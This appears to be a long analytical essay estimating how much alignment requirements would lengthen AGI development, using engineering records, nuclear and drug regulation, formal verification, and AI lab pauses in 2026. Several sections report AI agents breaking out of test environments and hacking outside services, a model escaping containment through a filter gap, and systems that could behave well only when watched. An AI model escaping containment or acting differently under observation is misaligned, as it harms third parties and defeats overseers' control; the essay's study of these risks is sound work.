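Teaching people about anchoring reduces its effect somewhat. Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*, studied 410 developers from 15 companies. They asked some whether they had written more than 1 line of code an hour on their last project, and others whether they had written fewer than 200. All then estimated their actual rate. Without training, the median estimates were 10 lines an hour after the low anchor and 100 after the high one. Among developers who had just attended a two- to three-hour workshop on biases, the medians were 10 and 30.

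The gap therefore shrank from tenfold to threefold. Workshop attendance wasn't random, however, so differences between companies and countries may explain part of the improvement. Shepperd and colleagues left three countries out of this comparison because developers there gave unusually high or low figures. They also note that earlier studies of training found moderate benefits at best.

Another remedy is to ask people why the anchor might be wrong. Someone who has seen 100X would write down why alignment might take only a little longer, and someone who started at 1X would write down what could make it take ten times as long. Shepperd and colleagues report that this technique, called considering the opposite, reduces the bias somewhat but falls far short of removing it.

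Jørgensen concluded that the only really effective method is to remove the misleading information before the estimators see it. He suggested that one person remove everything irrelevant from the material and that others then make the estimate. Anyone who knows what answer the client wants should not take part in the estimate. Afterwards the estimators can read what was removed, but they should change their estimate only for a very good reason.

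A survey of M could follow this procedure fairly easily. It would describe the two projects, leave out Yudkowsky's 50% and everyone's published credences, and ask an open-ended question about how many times as long the aligned project would take before showing the list of multiples. The private first round of the IDEA protocol serves a similar purpose, but it doesn't help if the background material already contains an estimate. No survey can remove 1X as an anchor, because M is defined by comparison with the baseline.

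Optimism needs different remedies. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that students made less optimistic predictions when they used the time they had spent on similar assignments. In another study, predictions were 10% too low on average for projects that used checklists of the work involved, compared with 38% for projects that didn't. A checklist for M should cover both projects. If it lists only the safety reviews, it may correct the aligned project's predicted time but leave the baseline's too low, which would make M too high.

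The choice of similar projects matters as well. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a government organisation that based its plans on an earlier project with an exceptionally skilled team. The new team was ordinary, and the project ran far over its budget and schedule. When the closest case is unusual, they suggest averaging it with the typical result for a wider group. If the closest comparison gave an M of 3 and a wider group averaged 1.6, the estimate would be 2.3. They weight the two equally on the assumption that the closest case is a moderately good guide, and nobody knows whether that is true for AGI.

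### A test of the answers

A simple experiment would show how much a printed list affects estimates of M. Researchers would give everyone the same description of the two projects, then use a random number to decide which list each person sees:

| List | Multiples |
|---|---|
| Short | 1.1X, 1.2X, 1.5X, 2X, 2.5X, 3X |
| Long | 1.1X, 1.5X, 2X, 3X, 10X, 100X |

Each person would give the chance that the aligned project finishes within each multiple on their list. They would then name the multiple within which it has an even chance of finishing, or answer "never". Without this second question, someone whose list ends below 8X couldn't report a median of 8X. The lists are the same length and both include 1.1X, 1.5X, 2X and 3X, so researchers could also compare the probabilities at those multiples directly. A third group would answer only the question about the median, without seeing a list.

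In Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen's experiments on software, a 200-fold difference between anchors produced a fivefold difference between estimates. If the same relationship holds here on a logarithmic scale, the 33-fold difference between 3X and 100X would produce roughly a threefold difference between answers. The real effect could be smaller, because the lists share most of their numbers and nobody presents the last number as a likely answer.

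The experiment wouldn't need many people. If about two thirds of the answers fall within a factor of 2.7 of the median, researchers with 50 people per list would have about an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the median. They would need about 150 per list for the same chance of detecting an increase by a factor of 1.5.

They should also record what each person thought about alignment beforehand, to compare the effect of the list with the effect of those views. Suppose the median answer was 1.5 with the short list and 4.5 with the long one, while people with opposite views of alignment differed only by a factor of two when given the same list. The list somebody received would then predict their answer better than their views did. The answers would therefore carry very little information about M, and nobody should use them to plan a project.

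If the medians were 1.5 and 1.6, the length of the list would have little effect on the answers. The answers could still be wrong, because both groups would have started from 1X and might share the same optimism about the work.

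## How much longer safety demands have made projects in other fields

Nobody has built an aligned AGI, but people have built many other things to strict safety standards, and some of them kept records. Yudkowsky cited this experience to defend his 50% figure. He named six demands a project might face: providing safety of any kind, behaving reliably in new situations that nobody can test in advance, surviving strong forces, avoiding a single catastrophic failure, holding up when optimization pushes the system into unusual states, and matching complicated details of what the user wants. As far as he knew, meeting a strong version of any one of these demands normally adds at least 50% to development time compared with a minimal version.

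He gave examples from several fields. A space probe needs extraordinary checking because nobody can repair it after launch. Rockets would be far cheaper if explosions didn't matter. The developers of OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system, probably spent well over 50% more time on each function. Surgeons would work faster if their patients were large plants and killing 10% of them were acceptable. He also mentioned hospital equipment and compared nuclear power plants with coal plants.

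He offered no data for any of these figures, and they don't all measure the same thing. The one for NASA's nearly bug-free code, 100 times the usual cost per line, measures money, while the one for OpenBSD is a guess about working time. He also tried to separate what safety itself requires from what bureaucracy adds, but the available records rarely distinguish the two.

### Software whose failure could kill someone

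The closest thing to a controlled comparison comes from COCOMO II, the model of software projects that we used earlier to turn effort into time. The USC Center for Software Engineering rates a program's required reliability by what happens when it fails, and gives each rating a multiplier for effort:

| Consequence of a failure | Effort multiplier |
|---|---|
| Slight inconvenience | 0.82 |
| Small losses, easily recovered | 0.92 |
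| Moderate losses, easily recovered | 1.00 |
| High financial loss | 1.10 |
| Risk to human life | 1.26 |

Dividing the last multiplier by the first shows that moving from minimal to strong demands multiplies effort by 1.54 if everything else about the project stays the same. Under an annual cap, M would also be 1.54, which is almost exactly Yudkowsky's minimum. A team that could hire freely would need only about 1.15 times as long by COCOMO's schedule formula. Yudkowsky's claim was about time and set no limit on staff, so 1.15 is the fairer test of it, and that is well below his minimum.

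Differences in team ability could also easily make a comparison of two real projects misleading. In the model, replacing programmers at the 15th percentile of ability with programmers at the 90th reduces effort by a factor of 1.76, a larger effect than going from the highest reliability requirement to the lowest. If the safer project had the better team, safety could appear to require no extra effort.

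Some kinds of care reduce the total effort a project needs. COCOMO II has another rating for how thoroughly a team finds and resolves its main risks before it settles the design. For a program of 100,000 lines, a team with the lowest rating needs 38% more effort than a team with the highest. A baseline team in a hurry would want to save that effort too, so this kind of care doesn't count towards M.

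Aircraft software must meet the DO-178C standard, which replaced DO-178B. Military Aerospace's *DO-178 and DO-254 compliance for unmanned aircraft avionics needn't be expensive* estimates that developing avionics under the older standard adds 20 to 40% to the initial cost, and says the newer one can cost more. If the cost reflects extra work, M would be 1.2 to 1.4 under an annual cap and roughly 1.06 to 1.12 with free hiring. This is a rough industry figure, and effort in this field is hard to predict. For one real project at the strictest level of DO-178C, an estimate built from effort multipliers was off by 40%, an error as large as the effect we are trying to measure.

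Both figures may also be low because the baseline is already fairly careful. A company that makes flight computers would test them thoroughly even if no standard required it, since customers won't buy unsafe planes.

### A kernel with a proof

Software can meet a much stricter standard than either of these. In formal verification, engineers specify exactly what a program should do and prove mathematically that it does, with a computer checking every step. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what all other programs can do). The proof, finished in 2009, covers about 8,700 lines of code.

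The team spent 2.2 person-years writing the kernel, including a prototype, and about 20 person-years proving it correct. The ratio of total effort to writing effort was therefore about 10, but nine of the 20 person-years went into tools and methods that later projects could reuse. The team expected a similar kernel to need only eight person-years, including the proof. The baseline is also debatable, since the 2.2 person-years include little of the testing and debugging that an ordinary kernel would need. A standard estimating tool gave four person-years for conventional development, and an earlier kernel of the same family had taken about six.

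| Verified project | Baseline | Effort ratio |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 with all its new tools, 22.2 person-years | Writing seL4's code, 2.2 person-years | 10 |
| seL4 with all its new tools, 22.2 person-years | Standard estimate, 4 person-years | 5.6 |
| A repeat, 8 person-years | Standard estimate, 4 person-years | 2 |
| A repeat, 8 person-years | The earlier kernel, 6 person-years | 1.3 |

Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the total a little higher, at about 25 person-years, and says repeating the work would take less than 10. The second row is probably the most relevant to alignment, because the first team to align an AGI will have to spend time building its own tools, and the baseline team will have to do some debugging.

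The seL4 kernel shows that a factor of 100, like NASA's, can reflect an inefficient method as much as a strict standard. By an industry rule of thumb, a strict form of security certification cost $10,000 a line, which would have been $87 million for seL4. If a person-year costs $200,000, developing the kernel conventionally would have cost $0.8 million, so certification would have cost about 100 times as much. The proof would have cost $4 million, and the team considered it far stronger assurance than the certificate.

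Proof also slows later changes. When the seL4 team added a system call that combined several existing ones, designing and writing it took one day, and adjusting the proof took up to a week. Another feature changed less than 5% of the code but broke so many assumptions that proving the kernel again took about a person-year. In Cotton-Barratt's terms, this extra work is an ongoing cost.

Moving the seL4 kernel to new machines looks more like a one-time effort. In an abstract for the seL4 Summit (2025), Gerwin Klein of Proofcraft reported that the share of Arm platforms with a verified version of the kernel had risen from 13% to 90% in a year. For one newly added platform, the existing proofs held without any work from proof engineers.

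### Whether AI has made proof cheap

Kleppmann (2025) explained in *Prediction* that few companies prove their software correct because, for most systems, the expected cost of the bugs is lower than the cost of the proof that would remove them. This is partly because users bear much of the cost of bugs. He guessed that only a few hundred people in the world knew how to write such proofs, and predicted that AI would make the technique mainstream.

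The first evidence from seL4 was encouraging but limited. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that proved 51.67% of 660 theorems from the project. The best earlier result was GPT-4's 27.06% on a different set of 340. In both cases people had already decided what to prove, and Zhang and colleagues also gave their model the relevant definitions and previously proved lemmas. For the original team, much of the difficulty was finding invariants, properties that stay true whatever the kernel does. Establishing them took 80% of the effort in the larger of the proof's two stages.

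Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree*, estimated the cost of using AI to produce the whole seL4 proof. The proof contains about 70,000 separate goals, or 140,000 counting all the versions in its history. At $12.60 per goal, the average for an existing proof agent on other problems, the total would be between $0.9 million and $1.8 million. People spent 11 person-years on the parts of the proof specific to seL4, which would cost $2.2 million at $200,000 per person-year, so the saving would be modest. But prices are falling, and Xu and colleagues' own agent cost 2.3 to 4.7 times less than Amazon's on problems that both could solve.

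By October 2026, Kaashoek and Zeldovich had used Claude agents to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel for teaching, as they describe in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026). The kernel has 6,657 lines of code and was not designed with proof in mind. The work took 102 days, including building the framework. They typed 6,058 prompts, typically about 13 words long, and the agents wrote nearly 1.3 million lines of definitions and proofs. They also found 11 bugs in xv6, including some that would have crashed it.

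Two people working for 102 days amounts to at most 6.7 person-months, compared with 20 person-years for seL4. However, the two proofs establish different things. The xv6 proof goes down to the level of the processor and handles several cores running at once, but it doesn't show that the kernel will eventually respond, while the seL4 proof shows that every call to the kernel finishes.

Still, M can be high when a proof takes little work. By COCOMO's formula, writing a program the size of xv6 by hand would take about 26 person-months. Adding 6.7 person-months for the proof would make M about 1.26 under an annual cap. If the same two people could have had agents write the kernel in a week, the kernel and proof together would have taken 109 days, compared with 7 for the kernel alone, and M would be nearly 16.

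*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) argues that proof is no longer an overhead. It describes one person who directed a fleet of AI agents on evenings and weekends for five weeks and produced a system with formal verification at every layer, from the application down to a chip design ready for manufacture. It argues that AI writes more code than people can trust, so the code is usable only with machine-checked proof. If this is right, a baseline team would prove its code too, and proof would no longer count toward M.

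The same work cautions that AI has made proofs easier to produce but has not, by itself, made them easier to trust. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's experience supports this. A computer checked their proofs, so they never had to read them, but somebody still has to confirm that the theorem means what it should. The statement of their main theorem depends on 4,627 lines of their own definitions, plus a model of the processor more than four times as long.

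### Nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island

The strongest evidence that safety demands can delay a project comes from American nuclear power. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down while dozens of others were under construction. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) reports figures that Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus published in 2016. The median reactor under construction at the time of the accident and finished later took 2.2 times as long to build as the median reactor finished before it, and cost 2.8 times as much, excluding interest.

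The ratio of 2.2 does compare times, but it exaggerates the effect of the accident because slow projects are more likely than fast ones to be unfinished on any given date. Suppose that each January from 1967 to 1978, work had started on one reactor that took five years to build and one that took ten. By the time of the accident, eight of the fast ones and three of the slow ones would have been complete, so the median for finished reactors would be five years. Nine of the remaining thirteen would be slow, so their median would be ten years. The ratio would therefore be 2 even if the accident had changed nothing.

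Construction was also becoming slower and more expensive before 1979. Pielke reports that reactors finished in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but by the late 1970s the same types routinely took 150 to 200. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work to comply with new ones. According to the Cato Institute, construction costs rose 190% among the 48 reactors that were started from 1967 onwards and completed before the accident. If safety demands caused these increases, the pre-1979 baseline already includes some of their effect, and comparing it with later reactors would understate the full effect.

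Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, tried to measure how much of the increase came from safety. They studied the containment building, the steel and concrete shell that keeps radioactive material in during an accident. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and they attributed the increase to three main causes:

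- About 30% came from inspections and other safety procedures that interfered with work on the site.
- About 30% came from research and redesign, for purposes that included both safety and simpler construction.
- Most of the rest came from workers getting less done for reasons that no regulation directly required, such as low morale and missing tools.

The redesign shows how hard it is to separate safety from ordinary engineering. The newer building can cool itself in an emergency without an operator, but it needs a steel shell five times as thick, which contributed more to the increase than any other single change. The engineers' choice of cooling method made the thicker steel necessary, so no regulator had to require it.

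These shares describe the cost of one building, so applying them to the construction time of a whole plant is questionable. The 2.2-fold ratio means 120% extra time. If we apply the shares anyway and attribute 30% of that extra time to safety, M is about 1.4, or about 1.7 if we also count the redesign.

Other countries built reactors much faster than the United States. Pielke gives averages of 65 to 90 months for France's main series and about 48 months for Japan. South Korea needed 50 to 58 months for one group of reactors, then 72 to 79 for the larger ones that followed, partly because of a scandal over parts certification. *A reply to Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016) objects that construction has slowed significantly in almost every modern programme that researchers have examined closely, and that cost studies that exclude interest hide this. Both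 can be true, since a country's reactors can take longer to build than they once did and still take half as long as American ones.

Pielke attributes most of the difference to policy. France and South Korea chose a design and built it repeatedly under a single utility, while American builders used many designs and faced rules that changed during construction. But Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs rose for all four standard American designs they studied as companies built more plants, and for three of the designs the first plant was the cheapest. St. Lucie-2 in Florida took only six years to build, even under the rules that followed the accident, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*.

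An aligned project would probably be in the American position, because nobody can settle the safety rules for AGI before construction starts. Each time researchers discovered a new way for a system to deceive them, the team might have to redo finished work. A rule that would have added a month at the design stage could add a year if it came after the work was done.

None of these records makes the comparison Yudkowsky proposed, between nuclear and coal plants. Eash-Gates and colleagues cite research showing that nuclear projects have longer and more frequent delays than other power plant projects. This supports his argument, although a reactor would be more complicated than a coal boiler even without safety requirements.

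### Medicines before and after 1962

In 1962 the United States changed its drug laws after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Until then, a company had to show that a new drug was safe, and could start selling it after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. The new law also required companies to prove in well-controlled studies that the drug worked, and to wait for the agency's explicit approval before selling it.

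Drug development took much longer after the 1962 law. Joseph DiMasi, an economist at Tufts University, estimated that the average time from first making a compound to approval was roughly 8 years for drugs approved in the 1960s, 12 in the 1970s and 14 in the 1980s. Development time therefore grew by a factor of about 1.75 between the 1960s and the 1980s. This probably understates the increase from before the law, because many drugs approved in the 1960s went through some or all of their trials under it.

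How much of this the law caused has been disputed since 1973, when the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Critics pointed out that the number had started falling before 1962, and that it also fell in Britain, though by less. Scientists may already have made the easier discoveries. Companies were also developing more drugs for long-term illnesses, and a drug that people will take for decades needs longer trials than one they take for a week. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and manufacturers, so some of the extra testing would have happened without the law.

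It is also unclear which demand caused the delay. Thalidomide never reached the American market because an official, Frances Kelsey, held up its approval under the older safety rules. The main new requirement in 1962 was that drugs had to work. In calculating M, the time spent meeting it counts partly as capability work, since a drug that does nothing hasn't reached the target.

### Spaceflight after three accidents

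In January 1967 a fire during a ground test killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1. NASA replaced the hatch with one that opened outwards, removed flammable material from the cabin and stopped filling it with pure oxygen on the launch pad. The next crew flew in October 1968, 20 months after the fire. NASA grounded the Space Shuttle for 32 months after Challenger broke up in January 1986, and for 30 months after Columbia broke up in February 2003.

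The ratio for the first pause is the time the Moon landing took divided by the time it would have taken without the pause. President Kennedy proposed the landing in May 1961, and it happened 98 months later, in July 1969. If the pause delayed it by the full 20 months, the ratio would be 98/78, or about 1.26. The true figure is almost certainly lower because, even with a safer capsule, astronauts couldn't have reached the Moon much sooner. NASA's Saturn V rocket first flew during the pause, and the lunar lander was behind schedule anyway.

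The Shuttle's two pauses took up 62 of the 363 months between its first and last flights, so the ratio of total time to time outside the pauses is about 1.2. This ratio measures interruptions to a working service, not how long the Shuttle took to develop.

In all three cases, too little safety caused the delay. Engineers at the company that made Challenger's boosters already knew that cold could stop the rubber O-rings from sealing the joints, and they had argued against launching on the morning of the accident. Redesigning the joints earlier could hardly have taken longer than the 32-month pause, which included the same redesign and an investigation. A baseline team that expected such an accident to stop its own work would fix the problem in advance, so the fix would add nothing to M.

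An AGI project might not get a pause. If the first serious failure happens after the system has reached the stated capability, the baseline project has already finished, so the damage doesn't add to its development time. In that case, M could be low even though the lack of safety harmed people outside the project.

### What the records leave out

Hardly any of these projects had a fixed annual budget. NASA and the nuclear utilities responded to safety problems partly by spending more, which shortened the delay. We can roughly correct for this in the nuclear figures. If costs rose 2.8-fold and times rose 2.2-fold, the builders spent about 1.3 times as much per year. At their old annual spending, they would have needed 2.8 times as long, assuming the plants were of similar size and the work could be spread out. Records from projects without a fixed annual budget therefore tend to understate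 M for a project with one.

The data also leave out projects that never finished. In 2017 a utility in South Carolina abandoned two reactors after spending $9 billion, and no table of completed plants includes them. If six of every ten careful projects fail to finish and the other four take twice as long as the baseline, the records will show a ratio of 2, although the median for all ten is infinite. Ofer gave a 40% chance to narrow IDA taking more than a hundred times as long or never finishing, and we couldn't use data of this kind to judge whether that was reasonable.

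Regulators in each field also wrote their rules after accidents had shown them which parts to worry about. The ratio for any one project doesn't include the time the field spent learning this. Alignment teams have seen small models deceive and flatter people, but nobody has yet seen an AGI fail. An alignment team would therefore have to protect against failures it can only imagine, which is why Yudkowsky thought it would need to strengthen every part of the system.

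### Systems that have to work the first time

Most of these engineers could make mistakes safely before the stakes became high. Drug companies test a compound on animals, then on a few dozen people, and abandon most of the compounds they try. NASA flew the Saturn V without a crew first, and sent two crews around the Moon before attempting a landing. An alignment team can also test weaker systems, but a system that detects that it is weak and under observation may behave well only because of that.

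The Shuttle is a closer match because it carried two astronauts on its first flight into orbit, in 1981, with no trial run. The flight succeeded, about two years behind schedule. The engines and heat-resistant tiles caused most of the delay, but the Shuttle couldn't have flown without them, so we can't count that time as extra time spent on safety. The first success also didn't show that the Shuttle was safe, since an unsafe system can work dozens of times before it fails. Insulating foam fell off the fuel tank on early flights, and hot gas damaged an O-ring on the second. These faults later destroyed Columbia and Challenger, respectively.

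Formal proof comes nearest to what an alignment team would want, because it covers every possible run of a program before anyone runs it. The xv6 proof also guarantees that a program nobody has checked, if run in a restricted mode, can't corrupt the kernel or change any files it didn't already have open. That could be useful for containing an untrusted AI.

It would be harder to prove that the AI itself is aligned. The seL4 team could state in a few thousand lines exactly what their kernel should do, but nobody has a comparable description of what people want from an AGI. If the description were wrong, a proof would only show that the AI matched it, errors included. The effort ratios for seL4 therefore apply best to the ordinary software around an AI, such as its monitoring tools and locked-down computers.

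### The ratios side by side

These records make Yudkowsky's minimum of 1.5 plausible but don't show that it is usual. The two largest time ratios, for reactors and medicines, reach 1.5 only if safety caused about 40% of the extra time for reactors and two thirds of it for medicines. In software, 1.5 fits the increase in effort better than the increase in development time. The cases closest to a first attempt, seL4 and the Shuttle, give either a high ratio of effort or no usable ratio of development time.

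| Case | Comparison | Ratio | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | Failure risks lives, compared with slight inconvenience | 1.54 | Effort; about 1.15 in time with free hiring |
| Avionics | With and without the older certification standard | 1.2 to 1.4 | Money |
| seL4 | Code and proof, compared with a conventional kernel | 5.6 for the first project, about 2 for a repeat | Effort |
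| American reactors | Finished after Three Mile Island, compared with before | 2.2; perhaps 1.4 to 1.7 due to safety | Time |
| American reactors | The same | 2.8 | Money, without interest |
| Medicines | Approved in the 1980s, compared with the 1960s | 1.75, cause disputed | Time |
| Apollo | Moon landing with and without the pause after the fire | At most 1.26 | Time |
| Space Shuttle | Years of service with and without two pauses | 1.2 | Time in service, not development |

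## Delays at AI companies, and the leads they are measured against

AI companies have also delayed their own work for safety reasons, but in many cases they delayed only the release of a model that their researchers could already use to build the next one. M depends on when a system first has both the stated capability and the required alignment, whether or not the public can use it. A delayed release therefore counts towards M only if the company spent the time making the system aligned.

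### Finished models that the public had to wait for

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but didn't publish the full model until November, because it worried that people would use it to mass-produce misleading text. It released smaller versions in between. The nine months added nothing to M, since GPT-2 was as capable and as aligned in February as in November. In August, two recent graduates published a model of the same size that they had trained themselves, so withholding GPT-2 after that did little to keep such a model from the public.

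OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. It spent part of those seven months training the model to behave better, which counts towards M, and part on work that any company would do before selling a product. No public record shows how much time went to each.

Leike's figures, nine months for GPT-3 and three months once his team could reuse its data and code, cover the same stage of development. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* lists the steps: collecting prompts and example answers, training on them, collecting comparisons between answers, training a second model to predict which answers people prefer, reinforcement learning, and human evaluation. Each step depends on the results of the one before and usually takes several attempts, so the work was mostly serial. If everything before this stage took a year, nine more months would give a ratio of 1.75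 and three would give 1.25. Both are too high for M, because the baseline team would need some of this training too.

In 2026, companies were still holding models back. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were giving some models to selected partners first and slowing the release of others. In September, OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behavior. Time spent correcting such behavior would count towards M, unlike the delay in releasing GPT-2.

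### Pauses in training

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, as it announced on August 18 in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

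A separate slowdown affected Astra, an upcoming model that had no part in the hack. On August 7, OpenAI told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model and would slow its development until the right safeguards were in place (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra began reaching users about four weeks later, Fortune (2026) reported on September 8.

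The second pause began after a research model escaped from a restricted training environment on September 20. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) explains that the model found a gap in the filter that controlled which internet addresses it could look up. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that the company can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

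If a project loses w days in a year, it makes 365 − w days of progress, so

M = 365 / (365 − w).

The eleven days in September give 1.03, the two weeks in the summer give 1.04, and together they give 1.07. These figures are for a complete stop in work, but OpenAI continued some smaller training runs, other research and work on products during the first pause.

The figures are too low in other ways. When OpenAI announced the two-week pause, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and many Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure machines. OpenAI wrote that the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but didn't give a total for the delays. Its new monitoring also uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. If an aligned project needed 20% more computing power for everything, and methods improved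 sixfold a year, it would have to wait about five weeks for better methods to make up the difference, which is longer than the two pauses combined.

We can't attribute all of this time to alignment, for the same reason we couldn't with the Space Shuttle. A team with no duty to align its agents might still have to stop if the agents attacked other companies, so some of the pause would have happened without that duty.

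By November, Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, although it had said in August that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

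Six weeks is almost a quarter of a six-month development cycle, so if all work had stopped, the ratio would be 1.23. But Anthropic's other research continued, and a run that starts six weeks late can use the improvements made in those weeks. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) used a model of AI progress to estimate the effect. In the median result, dangerous capabilities arrived only two or three days later. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded, thought this slightly too low.

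### How a fixed wait becomes a ratio

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to slow down recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models. In November 2026 he proposed requiring a company that trains a significantly more capable model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier.

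Suppose a generation of models takes G months to develop and the company makes no progress during a wait of w months. Then

M = (G + w) / G = 1 + w/G.

| Time to develop a generation | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.04 | 1.17 | 1.25 |
| 6 months | 1.08 | 1.33 | 1.50 |
| 3 months | 1.15 | 1.67 | 2.00 |

The multiple M rises as development gets faster, because the wait stays the same length while the work takes less time. Anthropic's models took eight months to gain 10.5 points on the company's capability index in 2024 and 2025, and three months to gain as much in late 2026. If we treat that gain as one generation, a 60-day wait would have made M 1.25 in the first period and 1.67 in the second. Alignment work that AI agents can speed up doesn't have this effect, since it gets shorter along with the rest of development.

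Amodei's proposal would have a smaller effect than the table suggests, because the company can continue its research during the wait using its best older model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delays. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. If superintelligence were otherwise two years away, M would be 1.17 for the 60-day wait and 1.05 for the 14-day wait.

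Lifland found that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These results roughly agree with Gould and Bostock's, but both analyses use the AI Futures Project's modeling, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. Lifland assumed that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement, which he called generous.

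A 14-day wait has more effect than a six-week delay because the wait recurs with every new model and slows the research itself. The six-week delay affects only one training run, and the research behind that run continues in the meantime.

The effect also depends on what the company can't do while it waits. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, considers three possibilities:

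- If the wait blocks only public release, the capability arrives on time and customers get it late.
- If it also blocks internal use, research slows down to the extent that it depends on the newest model.
- If it blocks further training as well, the next model is late too.

The post recommends blocking internal use, for ten days at first and perhaps up to 90 later. Blocking further training would give companies a reason to submit fewer versions for testing. Methods would also keep improving during the block, so capabilities could jump once training resumed.

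The AI Futures Project has suggested a much longer lag in *How to pace the US frontier*. Its best guess is that, for AI research, companies should use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This rule changes little when progress is slow, because a nine-month-old model is still nearly as good as a new one, but it slows research a great deal when progress is fast. The group considers this an advantage, because people who doubt that AI will soon improve itself rapidly should expect the rule to slow research only a little.

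### How much delay a lead can cover

A company that delays its work may lose its lead. Suppose the leading project would finish in T years with no alignment requirement, and its nearest rival, which has no such requirement either, will finish L years after that. The aligned project takes M × T years, so it stays ahead only if M × T is no more than T + L. In other words,

(M − 1) × T ≤ L.

To avoid falling behind, a developer can spend no more extra time on alignment than its lead. If it has a six-month lead and would need three more years without the alignment work, then M, the factor by which alignment multiplies that remaining time, can be at most 1 + 0.5/3, or about 1.17.

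| Time the baseline project needs | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.25 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 3 years | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.33 |
| 10 years | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.10 |

Yudkowsky's minimum of 1.5 would require a lead of 18 months on a three-year project. Ofer's median of 46 would require 135 years.

Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If that means a three-month lead, an M of 1.08 would use it up for a company with three years of development left. He called a six-week delay very substantial in such a race, and it would use up half of a three-month lead. But if Lifland is right that Anthropic's delay sets back dangerous capabilities by only a few days, it uses up much less. Customers may still notice the full six weeks, because they choose between products already on sale.

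The American lead over China is harder to estimate. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. In late 2026, the best downloadable Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones. But comparing public models can be misleading, because companies in either country may have better ones they haven't released.

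*Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* describes how a careful team could use up its lead. The post's hypothetical company could have its system improving itself within a year if it didn't care about the consequences. Because it does care, it might try to install alarms for dangerous kinds of thought, and find that nobody can read the system's thoughts well enough to identify the dangerous ones. Or it might try to stop the system from thinking about how to deceive people, and find that the system can no longer ask its programmers useful questions. Fixing such a problem properly could mean redesigning and retraining large parts of the system.

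Three successive problems that took four months each would use up a year. A commenter on the post says a safety-conscious group would need more than a year of lead time to avoid being overtaken, which is several times the gap Amodei describes. The post lists difficulties its author could think of in 2017 but doesn't estimate how many would occur, so it is more useful for understanding how a lead could disappear than for predicting how quickly it would.

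If development speeds up for everyone, leads get shorter. Suppose every project doubles its speed. A rival that was six months behind is now three months behind, and the three years of remaining work take 18 months. The largest affordable M is still 1.17, because the lead and the remaining work have both halved. Fixed waits stay the same length, so three 60-day waits, which would just have fitted inside the old lead, now total twice the new one.

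### When being late decides the outcome

The inequality can be used to work out who finishes first, but that isn't always what matters. Kokotajlo sketched three futures to illustrate which kind of competition might decide who controls the world. He did not claim that they were the most likely.

In the first, which he called FOOM, an AI system reaches a level at which it improves very rapidly and gives its owner a decisive advantage. The completion date then matters most. A project that finishes 100 days after its rival loses, even if its system is twice as capable at half the cost. On a three-year project, a 100-day delay gives an M of only 1.09. Lower performance may do no harm in this future, provided the system is good enough to start improving itself. High cost may also do no harm, because investors or a government would probably fund a project that was so close to that level.

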